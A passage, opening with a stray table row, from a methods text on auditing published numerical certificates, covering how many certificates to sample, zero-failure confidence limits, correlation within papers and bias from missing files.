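| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |

To show that fewer than 1% fail, the auditor would need 299 certificates with no failures, and the literature may not contain that many. A sample of 60 of each kind seems a reasonable target, since it would be enough to tell whether false certificates are rare or make up a tenth of the total.

These limits assume that the certificates are independent, so the auditor should take only one from each paper. Certificates from the same paper share a script, a solver and its settings, so they tend to pass or fail together. If 30 certificates came from six papers, five from each, with a correlation of 0.5 within each paper, they would carry about as much information as ten independent ones. The limit with no failures would then be 26% instead of 9.5%.

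Missing files can add more uncertainty than a small sample. Suppose the auditor can rebuild only 20 of the 30 problems and all 20 pass. The failure rate among papers that can be rebuilt is then at most 14% with 95% confidence. But authors who publish their files may also be the ones who check their eigenvalues, so the other ten could be worse. The share of failures in the full sample could be anything from zero to a third. The auditor should report that range alongside the pass rate, and contact authors more than once before counting a certificate as impossible to reproduce.
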